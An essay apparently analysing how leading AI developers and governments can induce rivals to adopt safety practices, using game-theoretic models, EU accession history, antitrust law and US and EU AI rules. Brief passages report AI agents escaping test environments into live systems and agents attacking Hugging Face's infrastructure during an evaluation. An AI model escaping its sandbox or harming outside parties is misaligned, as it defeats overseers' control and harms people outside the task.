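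This advice depends on the model's assumption that in a disaster the reckless developer loses its own earnings and nobody else is hurt. Under that assumption, a 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable if taking the risk speeds up development enough. If an accident could harm the public, fast development would stop being useful at a much lower level of risk, and waiting to impose penalties would be harder to defend.

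A follow-up paper, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), models a way to use penalties without knowing the risk. Developers may promise each other to be safe, and only those that break the promise face a penalty. Those that openly refuse are free to go fast. When the risk is low, developers refuse and innovation continues. When the risk is in the middle range, safe developers do well because they take precautions only with a rival that has also promised, so a developer that refuses has no cautious rival to outpace. But if the penalties are weak, some developers promise and cheat. The result also depends on developers noticing when a partner breaks its promise, which is the hard part of the voluntary scheme above.

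Han (2021), in *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation*, asks how an institution should divide a fixed budget between getting players to join an agreement and getting them to keep it. Each pair of players faces a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and can first agree to cooperate, at a cost they share. With a budget of 2 per player and a cost of 1 for cooperating, keeping the agreement remains the favoured strategy until the shared cost of joining reaches 2 if the institution punishes members who cheat, or 6 if it rewards members who comply. The reward also gives outsiders a reason to join, whereas the punishment applies only to players who have already joined.

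Cooperation often increases further when the institution spends part of its budget on rewarding players for joining, and the best share is larger when joining costs more. If it spends too much this way, players join, collect the reward and cheat. Han assumes that a unit of reward costs the institution as much as a unit of punishment. In practice, rewards become expensive when most members comply, because the institution has to reward all of them, whereas it may rarely have to impose a credible penalty. A leader with little money might therefore use rewards to recruit members and penalties to keep them from cheating.

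### How a weak safety rule can make products less safe

An inducement aimed at one company can change what another company does. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals or law firms. The developer first chooses how much to invest in performance and safety. The specialist then adds its own investment, and the two companies share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either company or both.

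In their simplest numerical case, the companies split the revenue equally, and work on safety does not affect the cost of work on performance. Each unit of safety in the final product brings in one unit of revenue, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table shows three cases calculated from their formulas, leaving out performance.

| Minimum safety | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
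|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.45 for the specialist's product | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 for the developer's system and 1 for the specialist's product | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A minimum of 0.45 makes the final product less safe than the 0.50 it reaches without the rule. The developer stops investing in safety because it knows the specialist must reach 0.45 whatever it receives from the developer, and the specialist then does only enough to meet the minimum. The developer's profit goes up and the specialist's almost disappears. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing in this case, because the developer would earn more by carrying on as before.

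In the third case both companies invest more and both earn more. Each would have gained from a promise that both would invest, but neither could trust the other to keep it. A minimum for both makes the promise credible. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule aimed at the specialist will backfire whenever costs follow this general pattern and, without regulation, both companies would have invested in safety and performance. A rule that applies only to the developer does not backfire.

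The proof assumes that companies always obey the minimum and that either company can make up for safety the other leaves out. The second assumption is doubtful for the most serious risks. A hospital software company can check its product for medical errors, but it probably can't remove a model's ability to help an attacker. If it can't, the model's developer can't rely on it to make up for missing safeguards, though the software company may then have to abandon the product. The practical step for a leader is to find out who else contributes to the product's safety and whether they would do less if the follower did more.

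### What happened when the reward was membership of the European Union

Ten formerly communist countries joined the European Union in the enlargement that ended in 2007. They first had to meet political conditions such as democracy and the rule of law, and adopt the body of EU law. Using case studies from many countries and policy areas, Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2004) found in *Governance by conditionality* that external incentives best explained why countries adopted EU rules. These incentives worked better when the EU's conditions were credible and adopting the rules imposed little burden at home.

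Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier (2017), in *The Europeanization of Eastern Europe*, restate the theory and review later research. A reward works better if it is large, tangible and close in time. Governments also need to know exactly what they must do, because vague demands lead them to delay or take the wrong measures. They need to believe that the EU will give the reward if they meet the conditions and withhold it if they do not. The reward also has to outweigh the domestic drawbacks of the change, including the drawbacks for anyone who can block it. A government that already wants a reform can use the EU's demand to overcome opponents at home, and a company's head of safety might use a customer's demand in the same way.

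The promise to reward compliance can conflict with the threat to withhold the reward, because what makes one credible can weaken the other. If the EU has little need for a candidate country, its threat to keep the country out is believable, but its promise to admit it is less so. As negotiations advance and the EU invests in preparing the candidate, the promise becomes more believable and the threat less so. A leader in AI has the same problem with a follower that is also an important customer or supplier. The follower can be fairly sure of receiving the reward, but may suspect that it would receive it even without complying. The threat is also weaker if another actor offers a similar reward on easier terms.

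Before the EU offered membership, the candidates adopted its rules selectively and to a limited extent. After the offer, the EU's conditions became the main reason for adopting them, and credibility mattered most. Domestic costs mattered mainly for the political conditions, which could threaten a government's hold on power, while clarity mattered for the technical rules. *European Neighborhood Policy* examines the EU's looser agreements with neighbouring countries. The EU's political conditions were ineffective there, which the paper attributes mainly to weak incentives and high domestic costs. This fits the theory, though the comparison is not controlled.

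According to *After conditionality*, virtually all the EU's new members complied with EU law better in their first four years than virtually all the old members did, even though the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier had expected compliance to suffer without that threat. Records of formal infringement warnings from 2008 to 2015 show much the same pattern, with Poland the main exception. Börzel and Sedelmeier found that new members did better than old ones in three of the EU's four enlargement rounds; the exception was the southern enlargement of the 1980s.

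These records may overstate the new members' compliance, since they count only violations that someone detected and pursued. *Capitalist diversity and compliance* (Ademmer 2018) describes research in which Central and Eastern European members write EU rules into national law well but struggle to apply them. But the studies that Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier review do not find application generally worse in the new members than in the old. On balance, the evidence is against a general collapse in compliance, though it is stronger on whether members pass the required laws than on whether officials apply them.

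Sedelmeier (2016), in *Compliance after Conditionality*, attributes the good compliance record to two legacies of the period before accession. Candidates had set up specialised offices to put EU law into effect, and these remained after accession. Governments had also come to see compliance as part of being a good member, which looks like internalisation. But even after the reward of membership had been granted, the European Commission could still take a member to court, and the court could impose fines, so we cannot tell from the record how much compliance would have survived without any penalty.

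The EU's position was much weaker on democracy and the rule of law. Article 7 of its treaty allows it to suspend some of a member's rights for serious and persistent breaches, a far heavier sanction than a fine. But all the other member governments must first agree that such a breach has occurred. Schimmelfennig and Sedelmeier conclude that the threat's lack of credibility undermined sanctions against members that weakened their democratic institutions.

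### Mending an inducement that fails

Large threats share the Article 7 problem. A government may hesitate to ban a developer whose models its own agencies use, and a company may hesitate to cut off a good customer. In the voluntary scheme, *p* has to include the chance that the leader acts on what it finds. Suppose inspectors detect 80 per cent of cheats. A ban that would cost the follower $1 billion has an expected cost of $80 million if the leader would impose it only one time in ten. A $200 million fine has an expected cost of $144 million if the leader would impose it nine times in ten. The leader can do better with a smaller penalty that increases with each breach, and it can give the decision to someone with less to lose by enforcing it. In the EU, the Commission could start a case over ordinary law without getting every government to agree.

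Paying too early creates the opposite problem, because the leader has nothing left to withhold. If testing costs $60 million a year, a follower that receives $200 million at the start has no financial reason to test in the second year. Paying $70 million after each year's tests would give it a reason every year. The follower may then worry that the leader will find an excuse not to pay, so the leader could deposit the money with a third party that releases it when the tests are complete. Where the reward can only come once, like EU membership, the accession record suggests using the period beforehand to build capacity that lasts. A follower that has hired a testing team and fitted tests into its release process can keep testing at a lower cost the next year.

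Minimal compliance is harder to prevent, because a follower rewarded for testing will usually do the least that counts as a test. It may run an easy set of questions the night before launch, or test a version of the model that it doesn't intend to release. The leader can tie the reward to the features that make testing useful, such as testing the final model, giving testers enough time and recording how the results affected the release decision. Detailed terms are clearer but go out of date as models change. Letting an independent evaluator choose some of the tests each time may help, because the follower then can't prepare only for the tests it knows. This makes compliance more expensive, and the reward has to cover the added cost.

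An inducement could also weaken an existing motive. Suppose a follower's managers test because they think it is right, and would give up $65 million rather than stop. Testing costs $60 million, so they test. A leader then introduces a penalty that makes skipping tests $30 million more expensive. If the managers start to see the penalty as the price of skipping tests, and would now give up only $20 million of their own accord to keep testing, their motive and the penalty add up to $50 million. That is less than testing costs, so they stop. If their attitude had not changed, the total would have been $95 million and they would have kept testing.

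These figures show that displacement is possible, but not that it happens among AI developers. *Cutting Corners or Saving Lives?* (2026), which models the pharmaceutical industry, warns of a similar problem, that technology companies may treat fines for skipping safety tests as an ordinary business expense. It also finds that once an industry has almost given up compliance, restoring it within a given time takes a somewhat larger incentive than keeping it would have taken. In the model, this happens because recovery from a low starting point is slow, not because motives change, but the practical advice is similar. A leader should find out what the follower already does before offering anything, and avoid attaching a small penalty to a practice that the follower keeps up willingly. Where the follower's staff believe in the practice but lack money, paying for tools and engineers supports their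 reasons for testing without putting a price on breaking the rule.

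## What a leading AI developer can offer or withhold

A leading developer can only give, withhold or promise things it controls, while a government can fine a developer or ban its product. The leading developer's closest rivals can do without most of what it can offer.

### Giving away tools and methods

The leader can publish its tests, the software that runs them and its records of what went wrong, which directly cuts the follower's safety cost. In the voluntary scheme described earlier, if free tools reduce the cost of testing from $60 million to $45 million, membership has to be worth $51 million instead of $69 million, and the smallest penalty that works falls from $171 million to $129 million.

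When a leader publishes its testing tools, a follower has no reason to doubt the offer, because it gets the tools before doing anything in return. But the leader can't take the tools back once they are published. They help a follower that wants to test but lacks the money or skill. They do little for one that worries about delay, since it still has to wait for the results before launching. A leader that wants to keep some leverage can instead lend engineers, and withdraw them if the follower ignores their results.

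Sharing safety methods can also speed up the race. A rival would learn almost nothing about building a better model from a guide to reporting incidents, or to dividing duties so that no single employee can release a model. Other methods are riskier to share. A technique that makes a model follow its developer's intentions more closely may also make it more useful to customers, and a test for dangerous skills may also reveal skills that customers would pay for. In Han and colleagues' model of a race, rewards work by speeding up the developer that receives them. So a leader has good reason to publish the first kind of method freely and to share the second kind privately, with developers that agree on how they will use it.

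### Restricting access to a model

In 2026 Anthropic released a preview of Mythos, a model far better at hacking than earlier ones, only to trusted partners, who used it to strengthen their defences. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. Both cases appear in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, whose authors helped with the bill discussed below and support it. OpenAI also planned to widen access to its models' cyber capabilities in stages through a programme called Daybreak.

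A partner with access to the developer's model gains time to find weaknesses in its own software before attackers have a similar model. A company left out has to wait or use a weaker model. The developer can credibly threaten to withhold access because customers use the model through its own service, where it can block their accounts. It would lose that power if it let people download the model.

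These restrictions governed who could use the leader's model and for what. Just Security mentions no requirement that a partner adopt safety practices in its own AI development. A leader could add one, for instance by giving early access only to companies that test their own models. This might work on a software company that trains a few models of its own and badly wants the leader's, but it is much less likely to work on a close rival, which already has a comparable model.

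A short lead weakens the threat further. In the example above, if the leader can only penalize the follower by withdrawing a benefit, that benefit has to be worth $171 million, before accounting for any free tools. Suppose access to the leader's model is worth $10 million a week more to the follower than access to the next best model. The leader would have to stay ahead for about 17 weeks. The median lead in Epoch AI's count was about seven weeks, which would make access worth about $70 million. Even the longest lead since GPT-4's lasted only 98 days, which would make access worth $140 million. Also promising early access to future models would make the offer worth more, provided the follower expects the leader to be ahead again.

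A follower can also copy what the leader withholds through *distillation*, which means training its own model on another model's answers. Senator Schiff's office's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), which supports the same bill, says that Anthropic caught Chinese laboratories using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said that the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable, a more constrained model than Mythos, in developing Kimi K3.

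Chris Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. He testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped reduce this lead to between four and six months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in cyber capabilities between closed models and those anyone can download had also narrowed, from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. A developer that distils a leading model avoids the conditions its owner sets on access, and the original safeguards do not reliably carry over to the copy. Such conditions are therefore most effective with companies that would honour a contract anyway.

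### Terms for business customers and suppliers

A developer can write safety practices into its contracts with companies that build products on its models. It could require a hospital software company to test its product before selling it, and cut off the service if the company doesn't. Laufer and colleagues' model suggests that the final product may become less safe if the developer then leaves the customer to do work that the developer used to do itself.

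A developer can use contracts to influence a rival only if the rival is also a customer. In August 2026, after the coding tool Cursor was bought by SpaceX, which has an AI business that competes with OpenAI, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. OpenAI set no safety practice that Cursor or SpaceX could adopt to keep the access, but its decision does make a threat of withdrawal more believable to other customers. They may respond by complying, or by making sure they can switch quickly to another developer's models.

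The leader buys chips, computing and data from suppliers that a rival may find harder to replace than the leader's model. The leader could ask a cloud company to require testing from every developer that rents its computers, but the cloud company would risk offending its other customers. If the leader paid the cloud company to refuse a particular rival, that rival could complain that safety was a pretext for shutting it out. The request would be easier to defend if the same terms applied to the leader and an independent body decided who had met them. This reasoning is based on incentives, and there is little evidence on how suppliers would respond.

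### Sharing warnings about attacks

The Frontier Model Forum has helped its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) exchange information about risks. Each member can gain warnings it could not produce alone, because the signs of a distillation campaign are spread across companies. An account that one company blocks may reappear at another under a different name. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggests that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behavior and prompts in a scrambled form that allows comparison. Members have a reason to keep contributing as long as the others do, so the exchange can continue without payment.

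In principle, the Forum could admit only developers that test their models, but at present a developer loses little by being excluded. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is not a member, nor is any startup. Meserole testified that antitrust law had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it.

More sharing would make membership more valuable, but the leader would still be reluctant to carry out a threat to withhold warnings. When several companies have comparable models, an attacker who wants to copy that level of capability needs access to only one of them. If the leader keeps a warning from a careless rival, the attacker can use the rival's model, and the leader's own precautions achieve less. Warnings should go to any developer that can handle them securely. The leader could more easily withhold joint research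 money or a vote on shared standards, since doing so wouldn't leave a rival exposed to a known attack.

### Promising to act if rivals do

In an essay on AI systems that improve themselves, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described this as a market leader saying publicly that it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products.

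The two-developer game shows why such a promise can be stronger than setting an example. Suppose the leader in the Prisoner's Dilemma promises to test if the follower does and not otherwise. If the follower believes this, it can no longer get 4 by refusing while the leader tests. It gets 3 if both test and 1 if neither does, so it tests. If the follower refuses anyway, the leader doesn't test either, so it loses nothing.

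The follower has good reason to doubt the leader's promise, because once the follower starts testing, the leader would get a payoff of 4 by breaking its word. To trust the promise, the follower needs a contract, an outside inspector, or the expectation that the two will deal with each other for years.

The leader has to worry that the follower will only pretend to test. Suppose the leader detects pretence with probability *v* and, if it does, stops testing too. A follower that pretends gets 4 if undetected and 1 if caught, or 4 − 3*v* on average. Honest testing gives it 3, so honesty is at least as good when *v* is one third or more. The leader needs much better checks when the follower has more to gain from cheating. If undetected cheating gives the follower 10 instead of 4, perhaps because it is close to a decisive lead, *v* has to be at least 78 per cent.

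Anthropic's statement was looser than the promise in the game. It described what the company expected to do, and it depended on every developer near the frontier agreeing and on systems for checking rivals' compliance that did not yet exist. If each of five rivals independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is only 59 per cent. With two rivals, it is 81 per cent. A leader could start with a smaller group or with a practice that is easier to check. Anthropic did the latter when it promised embedded evaluators, and OpenAI said it would match that promise.

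### Competing for customers who want reliability

If enough customers prefer a tested product, they can turn a Prisoner's Dilemma between developers into a Stag Hunt. The leader can advertise its tests and attract customers who want them, without threatening anyone. This incentive is credible because customers are acting in their own interest, but they have to be able to distinguish careful testing from persuasive marketing.

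Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued in September 2026 that developers already had strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace without coordinating, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). That same month, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed that AI agents had escaped from test environments, in some cases reaching live systems, which gives some reason to doubt that these incentives are enough.

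Customers care most about failures that hurt them, such as wrong answers and leaked data. But failures can also hurt others, as when OpenAI's agents attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Much of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which was not part of the evaluation the agents were in. Customers also gain little from some safety tests. A bank that buys an AI assistant, for example, has little use for tests of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Competition for customers should therefore do more to spread practices that serve both buyers and the public, such as checking that agents stay within their instructions, than to spread tests for rare disasters.

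### What the nuclear operators had

After the accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which combined several inducements that AI developers have mostly used separately, if at all. It used peer inspection, in which people who knew how a plant should work inspected other plants. It also rated plants and showed the ratings to chief executives. Its findings had financial consequences through insurance, and a public regulator with powers the institute lacked backed the arrangement.

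Each part deals with a different weakness of a voluntary scheme. Expert inspectors are better at telling a careless operator from an unlucky one, so the scheme can use a smaller penalty. Ratings help with governance because a chief executive who has seen a poor one can't easily claim that the engineers never reported the problem. An insurer can charge more for a badly run plant, so the operators don't have to agree to punish one of their own. An operator thinking of leaving the scheme also has to consider how the regulator would respond.

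Because these pressures worked together, a better safety record after the institute's creation would not alone show how much inspection contributed. An operator might have fixed the same fault to satisfy its insurer or regulator. The best test would compare similar plants under the same regulator, only some of which were inspected, but that is hard to do when the institute covers the whole industry. For AI, the case is better evidence that competitors can build such a system than that a rating alone will change what they do.

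OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning an AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that it was working on one, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that it would be modelled on the US financial regulator that oversees brokers and investment firms. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

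Without government backing, the body's main sanction would be expulsion, which a developer with a good model of its own could probably survive. Insurers could add pressure if large customers refused to buy from uninsured developers, but this would have more effect on ordinary accidents than on a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover. Peer inspection is also harder, because an engineer from a rival laboratory may learn something worth copying from an unreleased model. Musk's proposal that competing laboratories test one another's models before release would raise this problem. Using inspectors who don't work for any developer would reduce it.

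### What competition law allows

American antitrust law treats a decision by one company very differently from an agreement among competitors. A leading developer can slow its own releases as it likes, but if it agrees with its rivals that all of them will slow down, a court may treat the agreement as a restriction on output, like a cartel's. Courts automatically condemn some such agreements as *per se* violations. They judge others under the *rule of reason*, weighing each agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

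Safety is an awkward defence under the rule of reason. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one expert thinks the Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers* arguably prevents courts from weighing other kinds of benefit against lost competition. Another says industries have often used safety as cover for standards that hurt competitors. If the first expert is right, two developers could lose the case even after proving that their joint delay prevented an accident.

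A developer takes much less antitrust risk when it shares technical information with rivals. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* applies the same reasoning to model vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques. It treats talks about release dates, capabilities and training investment as riskier.

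Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an exemption. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had already said that regulation combined with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning a way to keep new competitors out. Stanley Woodward, then running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet any lab with a concern. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. Most of the Chamber of Commerce's experts took a similar position, rejecting a formal exemption but welcoming guidance.

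Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. He may be right, but a company's lawyers have to advise it before a court decides. Just Security argues that their caution is a central reason developers do not work together more, though it concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalry also play a part. Its evidence comes largely from the companies and their staff, who would benefit from weaker rules. Still, in late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors. A developer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan, but the answer often takes months. A 1993 law on joint research gives only partial protection, according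 to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

Guidance also leaves companies open to private lawsuits. On 18 September 2026, subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes the complaint as relying on a public call by Amodei for coordinated pacing and on rival executives' endorsements of it. The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous but argue that the alleged agreement unlawfully restricts competition. The filing does not establish that an agreement existed, but a leader who makes a conditional promise in public should expect someone to treat a rival's acceptance as evidence of one.

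### The proposed exemption

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July by Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would exempt two kinds of conduct from antitrust law. First, developers could exchange information or assistance about certain serious risks. Assistance includes software, data and staff, so a leading developer could lend a rival its testing tools and engineers. Second, developers could agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI to reduce those risks, if they first gave the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the restriction. They would not need the department's approval.

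Representative Bob Latta's earlier House amendment, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, referred to exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for delay. The Senate text protects the agreements themselves.

The listed risks include help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, loss of human control over an AI system, and theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. A pact to test models for weapons capabilities and hold back any that fail would probably qualify, but a pact to filter sexual abuse imagery probably would not, even though the filtering methods are more mature.

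To qualify for the exemption, the companies would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of what they did served another purpose. A company that receives information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. Even then, the Justice Department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase the listed risks overall. This could matter if careful developers agreed to a delay that let a careless one take the lead.

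The bill's protection for sharing information does not extend to boycotts, which is the most important restriction for a leader that wants to spread a practice. The strongest inducement the Forum's members could jointly use is to deny warnings and tools to any developer that doesn't test, and a court could well call that a boycott. The bill does not repeat this restriction for agreements to delay, but such an agreement slows its own members and takes nothing from an outsider. The bill would therefore make it much safer for willing developers to help and wait for each other, but would do little to help them pressure an unwilling one.

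Until the law changes, a leading developer has more freedom acting alone than with rivals. It can publish its methods, set the terms of access to its models and slow its own releases. Before agreeing to anything with rivals, it should define the safety purpose narrowly, keep prices and launch plans out of the discussion, and let each company make its own release decisions. If the plan depends on a joint delay, the developer should first accept Woodward's offer of a meeting.

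## What a government can offer or withhold

A government has leverage over developers for as long as they want to sell to its citizens, buy from its suppliers or work in its territory, whereas a leading developer loses much of its leverage when a rival releases a better model. The government's main difficulty is convincing developers that it will stick to its policy, because it also wants them to bring it economic growth and military strength, and the next government may drop the policy.

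### Selling in Europe

The EU AI Act applies to any developer that sells a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of rules for advanced AI by the Washington think tank CSIS, the heaviest duties fall on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, or of smaller models that the European AI Office designates. These developers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

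Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is larger. It can also order them to withdraw a model. In the voluntary scheme described earlier, the smallest penalty that made members carry out $60 million of testing was $171 million. A fine of 3 per cent reaches that amount when a developer's annual turnover is $5.7 billion. If developers expect the Commission to impose only a tenth of the maximum, the turnover needed rises to $57 billion. Enforcement began so recently that developers have little evidence of what the Commission will do.

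The Act describes these duties in broad terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the details. A developer that signs can demonstrate compliance by following the Code. One that doesn't sign has to justify its own methods and can expect more questions from the AI Office. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still binds Meta, but by refusing to sign, the company gave up an easier way to prove compliance.

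The most disputed part of the Code requires signatories to use outside evaluators unless they can't find a qualified one or the model is similar to an existing model considered safe enough. A developer in a hurry has reason to interpret both exceptions generously. Companies objected that the Act itself allows them to do their own evaluations. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chaired the Code's working group on technical risk mitigation, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework".

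### When developers follow European rules elsewhere

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. In her account, companies apply a European rule worldwide when the EU market is large, its regulators can enforce strict rules, its customers can't easily move elsewhere, and making a separate product for Europe is impractical or too expensive. The last condition is the most doubtful for AI.

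Suppose a developer earns a profit of $300 million a year in Europe before paying for a new safety practice. Applying the practice to all its products would cost $60 million. If a separate European version would cost $90 million, the developer applies the practice everywhere. If the separate version would cost only $30 million, it makes one. If both options would cost more than $300 million, it leaves Europe.

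How hard it is to separate the products depends on the practice. A developer can easily report incidents only to European authorities, or block certain answers only for European users. Testing is harder to divide because the same underlying model usually serves every market, and the developer will know the test results wherever it releases the model. But it can launch elsewhere first and delay the European release until the tests are finished, so users outside Europe get a model that nobody has tested properly. Developers are willing to treat Europe separately. In 2024, for example, Meta's licence for the Llama 3.2 models that can interpret images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, and Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation.

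American state laws now resemble the European rules in several respects, but this is weak evidence of a Brussels effect. CSIS argues that the two developed together. Many of the same companies and civil society groups lobbied in both places, and some of the same experts advised both. Bengio, for example, supported a California bill before he worked on the Code. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also influenced the computing thresholds in both sets of rules. Better evidence would be a developer that started a practice when the European duty took effect and also applied it to models it doesn't sell in Europe.

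### State laws that enforce a developer's own promises

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. All three laws require developers to assess and reduce severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, but they differ in how they treat outside evaluators and incidents.

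| Rules | Outside evaluation | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required, with two exceptions | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California SB 53 | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York RAISE Act | Optional, but the developer must disclose whether it used one | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
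| Illinois SB 315 | Required | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

These laws turn formal adoption into a legal commitment, so a developer that publishes a framework and ignores it now risks a penalty as well as embarrassment. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

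The fines are tiny compared with the cost of complying. A developer that saves $60 million by skipping its tests would still profit even if it were certain to be fined $1 million. The fines would deter it only if the state could prove many separate violations, or if the developer feared the publicity, the loss of customers or private lawsuits more than the fine itself. California also protects employees who report violations, which makes cheating easier to detect but can't make up for a maximum penalty so far below the cost of complying. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act.

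Enforcing a developer's own promises also gives it a reason to promise less. A developer whose framework commits it to two weeks of testing by an outside evaluator for every model breaks the law with a single rushed launch, whereas a violation is much harder to prove if the commitment is only to "appropriate" testing. The laws may therefore bring formal and working adoption closer together while making frameworks less ambitious. Comparing the frameworks before and after each law took effect would help show whether this has happened, although developers may also revise them for other reasons.

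SB 53 and the final RAISE Act apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue of at least $500 million. In May 2026 Epoch AI's database listed three models above that level, from xAI and OpenAI, and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. CSIS concludes that the two laws would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. That conclusion probably understates the laws' reach, since Epoch AI can count only models whose training computation it can estimate. Still, neither law would cover a start-up with a very capable model and little revenue.

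Legislators have mostly enacted what the largest developers already do. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have forbidden developers to release models that posed too high a risk, and both the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 at one stage required outside evaluation. None of these requirements became law in either state. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, no authority could have compelled it to. The laws can make existing practices harder to abandon, but a leader that wants to require something new and expensive should expect developers to fight to have the requirement removed.

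Developers may also expect the state laws to be short-lived, which would give them less reason to hire staff or change how they approve releases. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws his administration considers onerous. A draft federal bill from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, though it would impose similar duties.

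### The federal review before release

Mythos's ability to find software vulnerabilities prompted the White House to consider a mandatory review of the most capable models. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, described a process in which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe". The executive order issued in June 2026 instead created a voluntary framework under which companies can give the government access to their models before release.

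The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models, has separately agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This testing can help a developer that lacks expertise, because government specialists know things about weapons and foreign hackers that a company doesn't. It also gives the government early warning. But a developer can still release a model after a worrying test result.

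Developers may still have reason to cooperate. On 12 June the government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, which showed that it could restrict a model without a new law. A developer might reasonably hope to gain some influence over such decisions by cooperating early. Cooperation would then be induced by an unspoken threat, which would weaken if the government stopped using its compulsory powers. The White House Accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary, but it concerns how they govern themselves.

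### Paying for safety

A government can also make safety cheaper or more profitable. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, argues that tax credits and purchasing preferences are more realistic than new legal duties while American politicians fear falling behind China. His model for a credit on safety research is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which included a tax credit for developing treatments for rare diseases. Drug companies already had plenty of money, but the credit influenced what they spent it on, and regulators approved hundreds of such drugs over the following decades.

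Arbel thinks AI safety has the same problem. OpenAI, for example, promised its safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured but, by his account, gave it only 1 or 2 per cent. A credit would make it easier for a research manager to justify assigning the next engineers or chips to safety.

Deciding what counts as safety research is difficult, since studies have found that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability. Arbel proposes audits, and argues that companies would be irrational to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy into capability work. But even without a scheme, a company can claim the credit for work it would have done anyway.

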